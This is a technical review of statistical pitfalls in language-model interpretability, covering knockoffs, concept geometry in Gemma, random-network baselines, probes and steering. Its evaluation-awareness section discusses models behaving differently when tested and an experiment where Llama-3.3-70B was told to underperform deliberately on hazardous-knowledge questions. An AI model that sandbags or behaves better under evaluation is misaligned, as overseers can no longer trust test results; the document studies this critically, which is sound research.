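*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a method called knockoffs to this problem. For each feature, the method creates a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without using the labels. A feature passes only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy does. The number of copies that predict the label better than their originals gives an estimate of the number of false discoveries. About 25 per cent of the highly active features in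 one layer passed, and the paper describes the rest as noise or spurious correlations.

Knockoffs limit the share of false discoveries among the features that pass, but they don't show that the features that fail are unrelated to sentiment. The method tests whether a feature adds information about the label beyond what the other features provide, so two features that duplicate each other could both fail even if both track sentiment. A weak but real feature can also fail because the sample is too small.

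Tools of this kind are still rare in interpretability. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the things statisticians could develop.

### Correct the test or write new prompts?

For most labelled projections of language-model activations, writing new prompts is the better choice. In the running example with a true difference of two standard deviations, about 130 new sentences per class would be enough to detect the small held-out gap 80 per cent of the time. The test would not depend on the covariance or on normality.

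If the noise were isotropic with a known variance, the researcher could detect the difference more reliably by pooling all 180 sentences per class, refitting the axis, and comparing its z-score with the chi distribution. This would succeed about 98 per cent of the time, but it would show only that the class means differ in some direction, not that the fitted axis separates new sentences well.

Correcting the p-value does not change the exaggerated gap in the plot, so a researcher who publishes the plot needs to state how large a gap random labels would produce.

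The case for selective inference is stronger when new inputs are scarce, as with real attacks on a model or problems from past competitions. It is strongest for clusters, because new points have no cluster labels and assigning them recreates the problem. The researcher must still be able to state the selection rule precisely. Neufeld and colleagues note that full conditioning is unlikely to suit an unrecorded exploration, so someone who tried several prompts, layers and plots before settling on one will usually need fresh data.

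## Did the method produce the geometry reported for word concepts?

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported that Google's language model Gemma-2B represents categories such as mammal, bird and fish as the corners of a simplex, and hierarchy as right angles. Critics then got similar pictures from nonsense categories. Later controls showed that the words of a real category share a direction, but that the simplices and most of the right angles follow from the method.

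### Word vectors and whitening

The study concerns a model's output vectors rather than its activations. A language model's weights include an output vector γ(*y*) for each token *y* in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or word fragment. To predict the next token, the model computes a final activation λ from the text and gives each token a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(*y*)). Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens, and its output vectors have 2,048 dimensions.

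Only the products λ · γ(*y*) affect the probabilities. Stretching the output vectors along one axis and shrinking the activations to match therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, but it does change the angles between output vectors. Anyone who wants to measure those angles must first choose a scale. Park and colleagues chose whitening:

*g*(*y*) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(*y*) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the average output vector over the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix. They had argued in earlier work that whitening puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and its gender.

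*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists three properties that whitened vectors have regardless of the original data: their average is zero, their covariance is the identity matrix, and their average squared length is exactly *d*. Whitening therefore raises the effective dimension of the vocabulary to the full 2,048, which makes the separation expected by chance large.

### From a word list to a vector

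Adding a good "animal" vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "eagle". If such a vector ℓ exists, every animal word has the same product with it, and every other word has a product of zero. Park and colleagues set the length of ℓ so that the product for animal words is ‖ℓ‖². From these assumptions they derive several relations, of which the main one is

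ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) = 0.

In other words, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a step at right angles to it.

To estimate the vector for a category, they list its words, compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the whitened vectors, and apply a variant of LDA:

*u* = Σ⁺μ / ‖Σ⁺μ‖ and ℓ = (*u* · μ) *u*,

where Σ⁺ is a pseudo-inverse. Most categories have far fewer words than dimensions, so they first shrink Σ towards a multiple of the identity matrix. If Σ were exactly such a multiple, ℓ would simply be the mean μ.

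Park and colleagues score each word by dividing its dot product with ℓ by ‖ℓ‖², and the theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. But the words used for fitting average exactly 1 for any list, and centring makes the whole vocabulary average exactly 0. If the whitened vectors behave like independent Gaussian noise, the mean of *n* arbitrary words has length √(*d*/*n*), so the listed words lie that many standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary. For 100 arbitrary words, the distance is about 4.5 standard deviations.

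### Nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on five random categories of about 100 unrelated words each and found the same geometry. Three of these categories formed a triangle much like the one for mammals, birds and fish, as expected, since random centroids form a simplex. They also replaced Gemma's output vectors with untrained ones, and the animal categories still formed simplices and right angles.

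Another researcher drew words at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again found simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This difference is consistent with the animal vectors having a real component in addition to the one that arises by chance.

A simplex is weak evidence in any case. Park and colleagues prove that categories form one if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. But any three points that are not on a line form a simplex, and three random points in 2,048 dimensions will almost never lie on a line. A more demanding prediction is that the words of each category gather at its own corner. The published plots cannot test this, because they show the words used to fit the vectors, and nonsense words gather at their corners too. The simplices are therefore not evidence that Gemma has learned the categories.

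The criticism about joy and sadness was weaker. The critics expected the two to point in opposite directions, and they blamed the method when a plot seemed to show them at right angles. But they had made the plot from vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, without estimating one for joy. When one of the paper's authors estimated a joy vector from the critics' word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between the joy and sadness vectors was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. Joy and sadness can also reasonably be somewhat similar, since many sentences could continue with either kind of word.

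### A language with six tokens

The critics explain the right angles with a made-up language of six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose whitened vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another. Tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs", and *a* is also a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. The critics argue that the relations in the paper hold in this language even though the categories mean nothing.

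As printed, the example does not satisfy the main relation. The critics define the blegg vector as the sum *a* + *b* + *c*, which gives

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1 − 3 = −2,

or a cosine of −0.82. With the mean (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 instead, the result is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The mean is the right choice, since the estimator with shrinkage returns it for these vectors and it has the length that the theory requires. The critics' conclusion therefore stands despite the slip. (Centred vectors must add up to zero, so six of them cannot all be at right angles. But after whitening every pair has the same product, and the relation still holds by symmetry.)

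Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other either. They can all be nearly at right angles, because the cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 0.02.

However, high dimensionality alone does not explain the main relation. Unrelated child and parent vectors of equal length are nearly at right angles to each other, but the cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent is then about −0.71, far from the 0 of a right angle. The relation holds in the six-token language because the blegg list includes the lant.

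### The reply

The critics first responded to a version of the paper that lacked adequate baselines, as one of its authors acknowledged. Park and colleagues then added several and published the revised paper in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

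For each category, they fitted a vector to a random 70 per cent of the words and scored the other 30 per cent. These held-out words scored near 1 on average, while random words scored near 0. They then shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector for "Tuesday", and repeated the procedure. The held-out words now scored near 0. The results for verbs and for another model, LLaMA-3-8B, were similar.

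This is good evidence that words in real categories share a direction. If they share a fraction *s* of their squared length and the researcher uses the mean of *n* words as the category vector, new words will have an average score of

*sn* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*).

The smallest categories have 35 words for fitting. With that many words, a score of 0.9 requires *s* to be about 0.2, but *s* is about zero for arbitrary words.

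The word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so some of the score may come from leakage between forms such as "dog" and "Dogs". The shuffled baseline would not reveal this, because shuffling the vectors also breaks the link between forms. If every noun has four forms whose vectors have a correlation of 0.5, a held-out word has on average 2.1 relatives among the fitted words, and even a meaningless list would score 1.05/2.05, or about 0.5. With a correlation of 1 the score would be 0.68, so leakage cannot fully explain scores near 1 for nouns.

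*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* still calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" in its abstract. This is fair of the pictures, which remain in the revised paper, but not of the scores for held-out words. The critics fitted and plotted the same words in their random categories, so their findings do not contradict the later test on held-out words.

### Why nested word lists produce right angles

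Park and colleagues also tested the right angles with the shuffled vectors. When they used all the words, the cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent was close to 0 for both the real and the shuffled vectors, so their own control confirmed the critics' main point. Park and colleagues attributed the result to set inclusion, meaning that every word on the child's list is also on the parent's.

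Suppose the shuffled word vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The parent category has *N* words, *n* of which belong to the child, and each category's vector is the mean of its word vectors.

1. The product of the parent mean with itself is 1/*N*.
2. The product of the child mean with the parent mean is also 1/*N*, because each of the *n* shared words contributes 1/(*nN*).
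3. Subtracting the first product from the second gives zero, so the right angle is exact for any choice of words.

This is a form of double dipping. Chance inflates the squared length of the parent vector and its product with the child vector by the same amount, because the same words are used to compute both.

Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70 per cent of the words for each category, so that the child's words would no longer be a subset of the parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. The same calculation predicts this shift. Let *f* be the fraction sampled and *q* = *n*/*N* the child's share of the parent's words.

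1. The parent mean now comes from *fN* words, so its squared length rises to 1/(*fN*).
2. The samples have *f*²*n* words in common on average, so the expected product of the two means is *f*²*n* / (*fn* × *fN*), which is still 1/*N*.
3. The difference is now −(1 − *f*)/(*fN*). Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives

cosine ≈ −(1 − *f*) / √(1 + 1/*q* − 2*f*).

| Child's share of the parent's words | Cosine, all words | Cosine, separate 70% samples |
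|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 25% | 0 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.24 |
| 90% | 0 | −0.36 |

The formula applies to means, but Park and colleagues used LDA with shrinkage, so it is only an approximation. The approximation should be good for shuffled vectors, because their covariance has little structure and the shrunken covariance matrix should be close to a multiple of the identity.

In another baseline, which is easier to beat, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from 0. Unrelated vectors of equal length would give −0.71, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the cosine near 0 for the true parents. Set inclusion could still explain it.

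### What the right angles still show

Park and colleagues conclude from the split-sample test that right angles reflect semantic hierarchy. The test supports a weaker conclusion, because a nonsense parent concept can also pass it.

Suppose a category combines 100 dog breeds with 100 French cities. Suppose also that the word vectors in each half share 20 per cent of their squared length, and that the two halves have nothing in common. The parent mean is then halfway between the two child means, and the difference between each child mean and the parent mean is at right angles to the parent mean. With separate 70 per cent samples, the expected cosine is −0.02, compared with −0.24 for shuffled words. Held-out words would score about 0.95 on average on the parent vector. The category "dog breed or French city" would therefore pass both tests, although nobody would say that Gemma has learned it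 as a concept.

Shuffling individual words destroys the similarity among dog breeds as well as any similarity between dogs and other animals, so comparing the shuffled vectors with the real ones cannot show which of the two matters. A stricter control would keep small groups of related words intact and move whole groups between parent categories.

Part of the result is also automatic. If every word of the parent belongs to exactly one child, the parent mean is the size-weighted average of the child means, so the weighted average of ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) over the children must be zero, even with unlimited data. The test can only show whether individual children deviate from that average. For the WordNet categories, the individual cosines were close to 0, which suggests mammals and birds score about equally on the animal vector, as the theory predicts.

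Similarity between siblings is better evidence of hierarchy. Vectors for unrelated categories, such as dog breeds and French cities, would have a cosine of about 0. Park and colleagues found that vectors for categories with a common parent, such as mammal and bird, tend to have clearly positive cosines, which fell to about 0 when they shuffled the output vectors. They fitted these vectors to all the words, but the word lists overlapped just as much after the shuffle, so set inclusion does not explain the difference.

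The right angles also depend on whitening, so they are not a property of the output vectors alone. When Park and colleagues centred the output vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer near 0. This does not refute their theory, which requires a particular scale.

### An intervention that repeats the measurement

Park and colleagues also added a vector of length one, pointing from plant to animal, to the final activation. The log odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.1 on average, while those of a reptile word against a mammal word changed by only −0.06.

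The model multiplies the final activation by the output vectors, so the change equals the product of the added vector and the difference between two output vectors. It is the same for every text and can be calculated without running the model. The researchers measured the effect on the same words they used to fit the vectors, so this is another in-sample gap. Two arbitrary lists of *n* words would give a change of about √(2*d*/*n*), or 6.4 for 100 words each, and the average change between two parts of the same list would be zero.

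The largest effect listed, 14.4 for scientists against contestants, exceeds the 9.0 expected by chance from arbitrary lists of 50 words, the minimum size in the study. But if each list contained four forms of every word, and those forms had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the value expected by chance would be about 14.3. The values that average −0.06 also have a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds between a typical reptile word and mammal word rose or fell by a factor of about three.

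### Later tests

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) asked whether the right angles require anything specific to language models. They counted how often pairs of words occur near each other in Wikipedia and found that this frequency, corrected for how common each word is, falls roughly exponentially with the words' distance in the WordNet tree. They built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone, then estimated category vectors from separate 70 per cent samples.

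The artificial vectors were nearly at right angles in the same way as Gemma's. Nava and Wyart conclude that the pattern can arise from the statistics of which words occur together, so it does not require a special mechanism for hierarchy. Their theory also predicts that the right angles are only approximate, even without noise.

They also tested the hierarchy without fitting any category vectors. They sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet and compared the main directions of variation among the words' output vectors with those the theory predicts. For a tree of organisms, for example, the first split should separate plants from animals, and later ones birds from fish. Gemma's vectors matched the predictions better than vectors shuffled across the vocabulary or within each tree. Since the word labels did not determine the directions, this is stronger evidence of hierarchy than the right angles.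 The match remained without whitening. It also appeared, though much more weakly, in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B.

Nava and Wyart repeated the held-out test with one token per WordNet entry, which removes most of the plurals and capitalised duplicates. Held-out words still scored higher on their category's vector than random words did. The evidence that categories have directions therefore does not depend on fitting a vector to "dog" and then testing it on "Dogs".

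In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for hierarchy in intermediate layers and included names that span several tokens, neither of which the original method can do. They fitted linear maps between the activations for a child, such as Osaka, and its parent, Japan. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps identified the correct parent for 68 per cent of locations and 72 per cent of organisms, compared with 41 and 44 per cent when the researchers used the average activation of each parent's children. These figures may somewhat overstate the maps' accuracy, because the researchers kept only examples that the model answered correctly and reported settings that gave high scores. The results support a linear representation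 of hierarchy, but the researchers did not test whether it involves right angles.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports right angles between parent vectors and child-minus-parent vectors at every layer, and an average cosine of 0.72 between child and parent. Nested lists of arbitrary words would also give right angles, with a cosine of √*q* between child and parent, where *q* is the fraction of the parent's words that are also in the child's list. If that fraction is 52 per cent, the cosine is 0.72. On their own, these two results could therefore reflect either a learned hierarchy or set inclusion.

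## If separation holds on new data, has the network learned the concept?

Separation on new data shows that the activations carry information about the label, but not necessarily that the network has learned the concept. A network with random weights can produce the same separation, and so can a direction that tracks the phrasing of the prompts. Even if the direction tracks the concept, the network may never use that direction.

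### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. When they analyzed the scans with the standard methods of the time, without correcting for multiple tests, some voxels seemed to respond.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similarly awkward result for neural networks. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues took BERT, an early language model, and replaced all its weights with random numbers. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted the label better than chance in cross-validation.

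The comparison with the salmon is a loose one. The salmon's active voxels were noise, so a second scan would have shown different ones. Some of the correlations with principal components may be noise of this kind too. But the probe's success would probably persist with thousands of new reviews, because a random network still passes on the words it receives:

1. The network gives each word *j* its own random vector *r*_j. If *c*_j is the share of the review's words that are word *j*, the average activation is roughly the sum of *c*_j *r*_j over all words.
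2. A probe with weight vector *v* therefore gives the review a score of about Σ *c*_j (*v* · *r*_j).
3. This is a weighted word count, in which *v* · *r*_j is the weight of word *j*. In BERT's 768 dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the probe can give "wonderful" a positive weight and "awful" a negative one with little interference between them.

Later layers mix the words together, but each layer also passes on its input, so much of the word count survives. New reviews contain "awful" too, so the problem will not show up however the reviews are split.

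Méloux and colleagues tested what training contributed by repeating the whole analysis on 20 copies of each network with random weights. As in a test with 20 shuffles, a trained layer is significant at the 0.05 level only if it beats all 20 copies.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Weights randomised | Result for the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 review sentences | BERT | All | Every layer far better than guessing, none significantly better than the random copies |
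| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | All | Only the middle layers significantly better than the random copies |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | All except the input embeddings | Final layers about 25 standard deviations above the random copies |

The experiment with places uses a different baseline, in which the random copies of the model keep the trained input embeddings. These are the vectors that the model looks up for each word fragment before its first layer. The embeddings alone predicted the coordinates better than chance, and passing them through random layers made the predictions worse. Comparing the trained model with these copies tests whether the later layers contribute anything, but a tie would not have shown that training was irrelevant, because the embeddings were also trained.

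Later layers can matter more when the text is longer. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that input embeddings were enough to detect a concept such as ambition in a few sentences, but not in longer passages. They also replaced the activations with random values, and accuracy dropped to about 50 per cent. This shows that the probe needs some information about the input, but it doesn't replace a test on a network with random weights, whose activations still contain plenty of that information.

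BERT may still have learned something about sentiment even though it tied with random networks. If counting words already gives most of the right answers, a trained network has little room to do better. In the sentiment experiment, BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers but never became significant. Sentences whose individual words suggest the wrong sentiment, such as "not bad at all", would be a better test of what a trained network has learned.

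### Directions that follow the wording

A trained network can also separate classes by vocabulary, and research on evaluation awareness shows that this is hard to rule out. Such awareness matters because safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved better during them.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B. They fitted difference-of-means directions to several sets of contrasting prompts and scored the directions on a public collection of test prompts and real user requests. The direction they chose for further work had an AUROC of 0.816 at its best layer. A random direction gave 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the direction reflected evaluation awareness rather than spurious correlations.

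Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on the same collection using only the counts of 725 words. Its cross-validated AUROC was 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated a user, because the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions. Unlike the directions of Nguyen and colleagues, this classifier was trained on the collection's own labels, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But any direction that responds to the multiple-choice format will separate these classes, even if it has nothing to do with being tested.

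In the main experiment, Noël varied the prompts used to build the direction. Noël paired each of six ways of telling a model that it was being evaluated with each of six ways of telling it that it was in ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs of framings. The task text was identical in all of them. For each pair, Noël computed a difference-of-means direction in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, scored the collection along it, and recorded the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across layers. Other researchers had used this score to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and had disagreed.

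Whether scores rose with model size depended on which framings were contrasted. One evaluation framing described a trial monitored by human supervisors. Contrasting it with an agent halfway through a job for a user gave scores of 0.170, 0.176, 0.189 and 0.217 from the smallest model to the largest, a correlation of +0.94 with the logarithm of model size. Contrasting it with a private everyday chat gave 0.242, 0.187, 0.186 and 0.188, a correlation of −0.82. Across all 36 pairs of framings, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

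That range is less striking than it looks, because with four models and purely random scores, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and 36 draws would typically run from about −0.95 to +0.95. Splitting the scored prompts in half gives better evidence. The 36 framing pairs' slopes on one half correlated at 0.78 with their slopes on the other, so each pair has a fairly stable slope of its own. Two other model families, one of them with six sizes, also showed both positive and negative correlations.

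Ordinary held-out testing would not have revealed this. Two directions built from the same framings and different halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, which looks like a very well-measured concept, but directions built from different framings averaged only 0.37. Adding more task texts would therefore barely improve the reliability of the comparison between models. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would need about nine framings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and more if they differ less.

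Heidari and colleagues argue that their direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features, because the two prompts in each of their 16 pairs match in style, length and topic. Matching helps, but Noël's direction still depended on how the prompt announced the test, even though the task text matched exactly.

#### A floor for directions without content

An AUROC of 0.5 is the wrong baseline for a collection whose classes differ in many ways. Noël estimated a better baseline using 204 pairs of prompts that another researcher had released. Noël randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the evaluation prompt, rebuilt the direction and again took the best layer. The resulting direction has no consistent meaning, yet its score was 70 to 116 per cent of the published direction's score, depending on the model and the prompt format. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROCs of these directions were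 on average about 0.2 away from 0.5, slightly further than the published direction's.

Scoring the shuffled directions against the original labels is right here, because the published direction came from other prompts.

Noël ran the comparison for 11 combinations of model and concept, covering evaluation awareness and refusal of harmful requests. Only three exceeded their floor by two standard deviations. The median excess was 1.8 standard deviations, whereas directions without content should average about zero. Together, the results suggest some signal above the floor, although the evidence for most individual directions is too weak to establish it.

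Noël acknowledges several limits. The main reliability estimates come from four models in one family, and the estimates differed in size in the other families. The framings were designed rather than sampled from what researchers usually write. An earlier finding that the score rises with model size across 15 models survived the one correction Noël could apply, with the correlation falling only from 0.60 to 0.56. Most importantly, the study concerns what this score measures and leaves open whether models represent that they are being evaluated.

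#### Changing the format and the concept separately

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested the influence of format in Llama-3.1-8B. One probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests of similar length. When a language model rewrote user requests as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as evaluation. When evaluation prompts were written in a conversational style, it classified none of them as evaluation. Making the user requests more formal without changing their structure had almost no effect.

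Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. This probe classified 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and all the conversational test prompts as evaluation, which Devbunova takes as a sign that it had learned the underlying concept.

This conclusion is too strong. The four kinds of prompt came from different sources or had gone through different processing, and the test prompts came from the same four groups. If each group forms a cluster, a flat boundary in so many dimensions can generally separate the clusters under any labelling of the groups, even a meaningless one. The probe may have learned only which groups share a label. It also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation prompts, although they all are. Holding out entire sources from training would be a better test.

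Another remedy is to build pairs that differ only in the concept. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, did this by inserting a single bug into correct programs. On one benchmark, directions fitted to these pairs were 83.3 per cent accurate on held-out pairs. But when used to pick a correct program from four independently written candidates, they were 19.6 per cent accurate, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Directions fitted to pairs made of a correct solution and a separate failed attempt reached 56.7 per cent.

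On a second benchmark, the tidy pairs did only slightly worse than the others, at 47.6 per cent compared with 52.8. So a minimal pair sometimes isolates the wrong thing, in this case the difference between a program and a damaged copy of it.

### Reading a direction and pushing along it

Suppose a direction does track the concept in new wordings, formats and sources. Showing that the network uses it still takes an intervention. Removing the direction tests whether the network depends on it in normal operation. Adding it, which is called steering, tests whether the network responds to it:

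*h*′ = *h* + *a*‖*h*‖*w*,

where *h* is the activation, *w* a direction of length one and *a* the strength.

Neither test is conclusive when it fails. Other parts of a network can compensate for a missing component, so removing a direction may have no effect even if the network normally uses it. Steering can fail because the best direction for reading a concept is often a poor one for changing it. For example, an activation might have two coordinates, the first equal to the concept plus noise and the second equal to the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise. But only the first coordinate differs between the classes on average. A push of length one along the probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2, raises the first coordinate by only about 0.71 and lowers the second by the same amount.

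In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions between a regularised form of LDA and the difference of means in three language models. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best directions for reading were close to LDA, with a held-out AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. But these directions shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means, which was clearly worse for reading.

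For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. The relationship between reading and steering therefore varies by concept, so a researcher has to measure both.

Equalising the side effects matters because a strong enough push in any direction will change something. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the share that turned into "I don't know" or similar rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Without that control, the part of the effect that arose because the models' answers were easily changed would have looked like evidence about the concept.

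A steering experiment by Nguyen and colleagues illustrates the danger. They told Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent, and then measured how much of the lost 43 points they could recover by steering along each direction. Their evaluation-awareness probes recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, while features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25 per cent. They concluded that features related to evaluation could partly undo the deliberate underperformance.

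But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8 per cent. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent, which counts as a 22 per cent recovery on this measure. Even the best feature raised accuracy to only about 26 per cent. These features may have disrupted the model's ability to pick wrong answers reliably, rather than restoring its tendency to answer correctly.

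### Circular interventions

An intervention changes the network, but researchers still have to choose its layer, strength and direction. If they use the test prompts to choose them, the result is circular in the same way as a fitted plot.

Suppose steering changes some answers at random but has no systematic effect, and a model shows the behaviour of interest on half of 100 test prompts. A researcher who tries five strengths at each of ten layers gets 50 results, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the results were independent, the highest would be about 11 points above the true rate on average. In practice they are correlated, so the gap would be somewhat smaller.

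The choice of strength can also have a large real effect. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems at eight strengths. The model scored 18.2 per cent without steering, and between 3.8 and 42.6 per cent with one of the paper's steering vectors. A gain of 24 points is far too large to have arisen by chance from picking the best of eight scores. A second vector's best score was 44.2 per cent, but the difference between the two vectors' best scores is less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence about which vector is better.

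Researchers can avoid the bias by making these choices on prompts outside the final test. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that answer questions about images, selects its layers and strengths on development sets. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tunes both on five questions from the set used to build its steering vectors. Choices based on only five questions will often be poor, but they do not inflate the result as long as the final test uses different questions.

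Sadeghi and Becker used one held-out set to choose the best direction for steering sentiment and another to measure its effect, which was 27 to 56 per cent larger than that of the difference of means. Selection on the test data therefore cannot explain the advantage. But the finding was not general. When the researchers fitted the directions to texts like those they steered, the advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

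A direction can also pass a causal test through a pathway that the network never normally uses. For example, a tiny network might turn a number *x* into three internal numbers, (*x*, *x*, 0), and output the first plus twice the third. In a method called patching, a researcher runs it on 1 and on −1, then copies the component along the direction (0, 1, 1) from the second run into the first.

1. The internal numbers for *x* = 1 are (1, 1, 0), and those for *x* = −1 are (−1, −1, 0).
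2. Copying the component changes the first set to (1, 0, −1).
3. The output is now 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, exactly what the network gives for *x* = −1.

The network uses the first number, which the patch never touched, although the test seems to show that it stores *x* along (0, 1, 1). The second number varies with *x* but has no effect on the output, while the third affects the output but is always zero unless patched. The direction combines the two, so patching along it changes the output. Patching the second and third numbers separately would reveal the problem, since neither patch changes the output on its own. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect.

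### Is prediction and control enough?

Some researchers conclude more generally that features of the activations need not be features of the model. Activations reflect many patterns in the data, including ones that the network's later layers ignore or break down differently.

For example, suppose a network represents colour in one coordinate, with blue as 1 and red as −1, and shape in another, with square as 1 and circle as −1. Later layers use colour and shape independently. A researcher looking for blue squares could fit the direction (1, 1). Blue squares score 2 along it and all other objects score 0 or −2, so the separation is perfect and holds on new images. Adding the direction to any object's representation also makes later layers treat the object as bluer and squarer. The direction therefore predicts which objects are blue squares and can be used to change the network's behaviour,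 even though the network has no separate feature for blue squares.

Méloux and colleagues would not necessarily count this as a failure. They treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, to be judged by how well it helps researchers answer a stated set of questions about prediction and intervention. On this view there is no single correct explanation, but once the questions are fixed, which explanation is best for answering them is an objective matter. The direction (1, 1) is good enough if the purpose is to find blue squares.

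The pragmatic view also offers a way to settle the disagreement, by adding questions on which the explanations differ. If the network had a separate feature for blue squares, removing it should not affect red circles. But removing the direction (1, 1) sends both blue squares and red circles to (0, 0), so the network loses the colour and shape of both. A researcher who tests only blue squares would miss the effect on red circles.

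For many purposes, a direction that predicts and controls behaviour in new cases is enough evidence, provided that the cases are new in the respects that matter. A jailbreak filter has to work on the prompts that users send, and its operators may not care how the network represents them. A claim that a model recognises when it is being tested needs to hold across framings, formats and sources. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness directions meet the standard on new questions from TruthfulQA, but the examples used to fit them came from the same benchmark, so that result alone does not show that they would make a model more truthful elsewhere.

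## What should a figure show before it counts as evidence?

The evidence a labelled projection needs depends on what the researcher uses it to claim. If the plot is only an illustration, one sentence in the caption is enough. To claim that the network uses the concept, the researcher needs an experiment, and the plot can be at most a small part of the evidence.

### A standard that rises with the claim

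| Claim | What the researcher should add | Result that leaves the claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| These points separate along this axis | A caption saying that the axes were fitted on the points shown | None, if the plot is drawn correctly |
| New points would separate | Held-out points, a split that keeps related items together, and a refitted shuffled-label comparison | The gap is no larger than shuffled labels give |
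| Training produced the separation | The same analysis on untrained networks, and a classifier that sees only surface features such as word counts | Either baseline does as well |
| The network uses the separation | An intervention on cases that played no part in choosing the direction, layer or strength | Directions fitted to shuffled labels change the output as much |

Claims about training and claims about use normally need the held-out evidence too, but neither kind of claim requires evidence for the other. For example, someone who wants to steer a model along a direction does not have to show that an untrained network lacks that direction.

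A result in the last column does not prove the claim false. Under Eftekharizadeh's evidence standard for claims about mechanisms, a favourable result has to beat its control before anyone can claim causal use, and even then it may not be enough. A result that fails to beat its control shows only that one intervention, at one place and strength, produced no evidence.

Verbs such as "captures" and "encodes" make it hard to tell which claim a researcher is making. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability papers to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, without wording that could be read either way. The same rule would help in captions, where "separates new sarcastic remarks from sincere ones" is clearer and easier to check than "captures sarcasm".

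### What the caption should state

To judge a gap, a reader needs to know:

- the number of points in each class, and how many independent sources they come from, such as templates or writers
- the number of dimensions that entered the fit, and the effective dimension after any rescaling
- every choice the researcher made with the labels, including the layer, token position, neurons and discarded examples, and how many options there were
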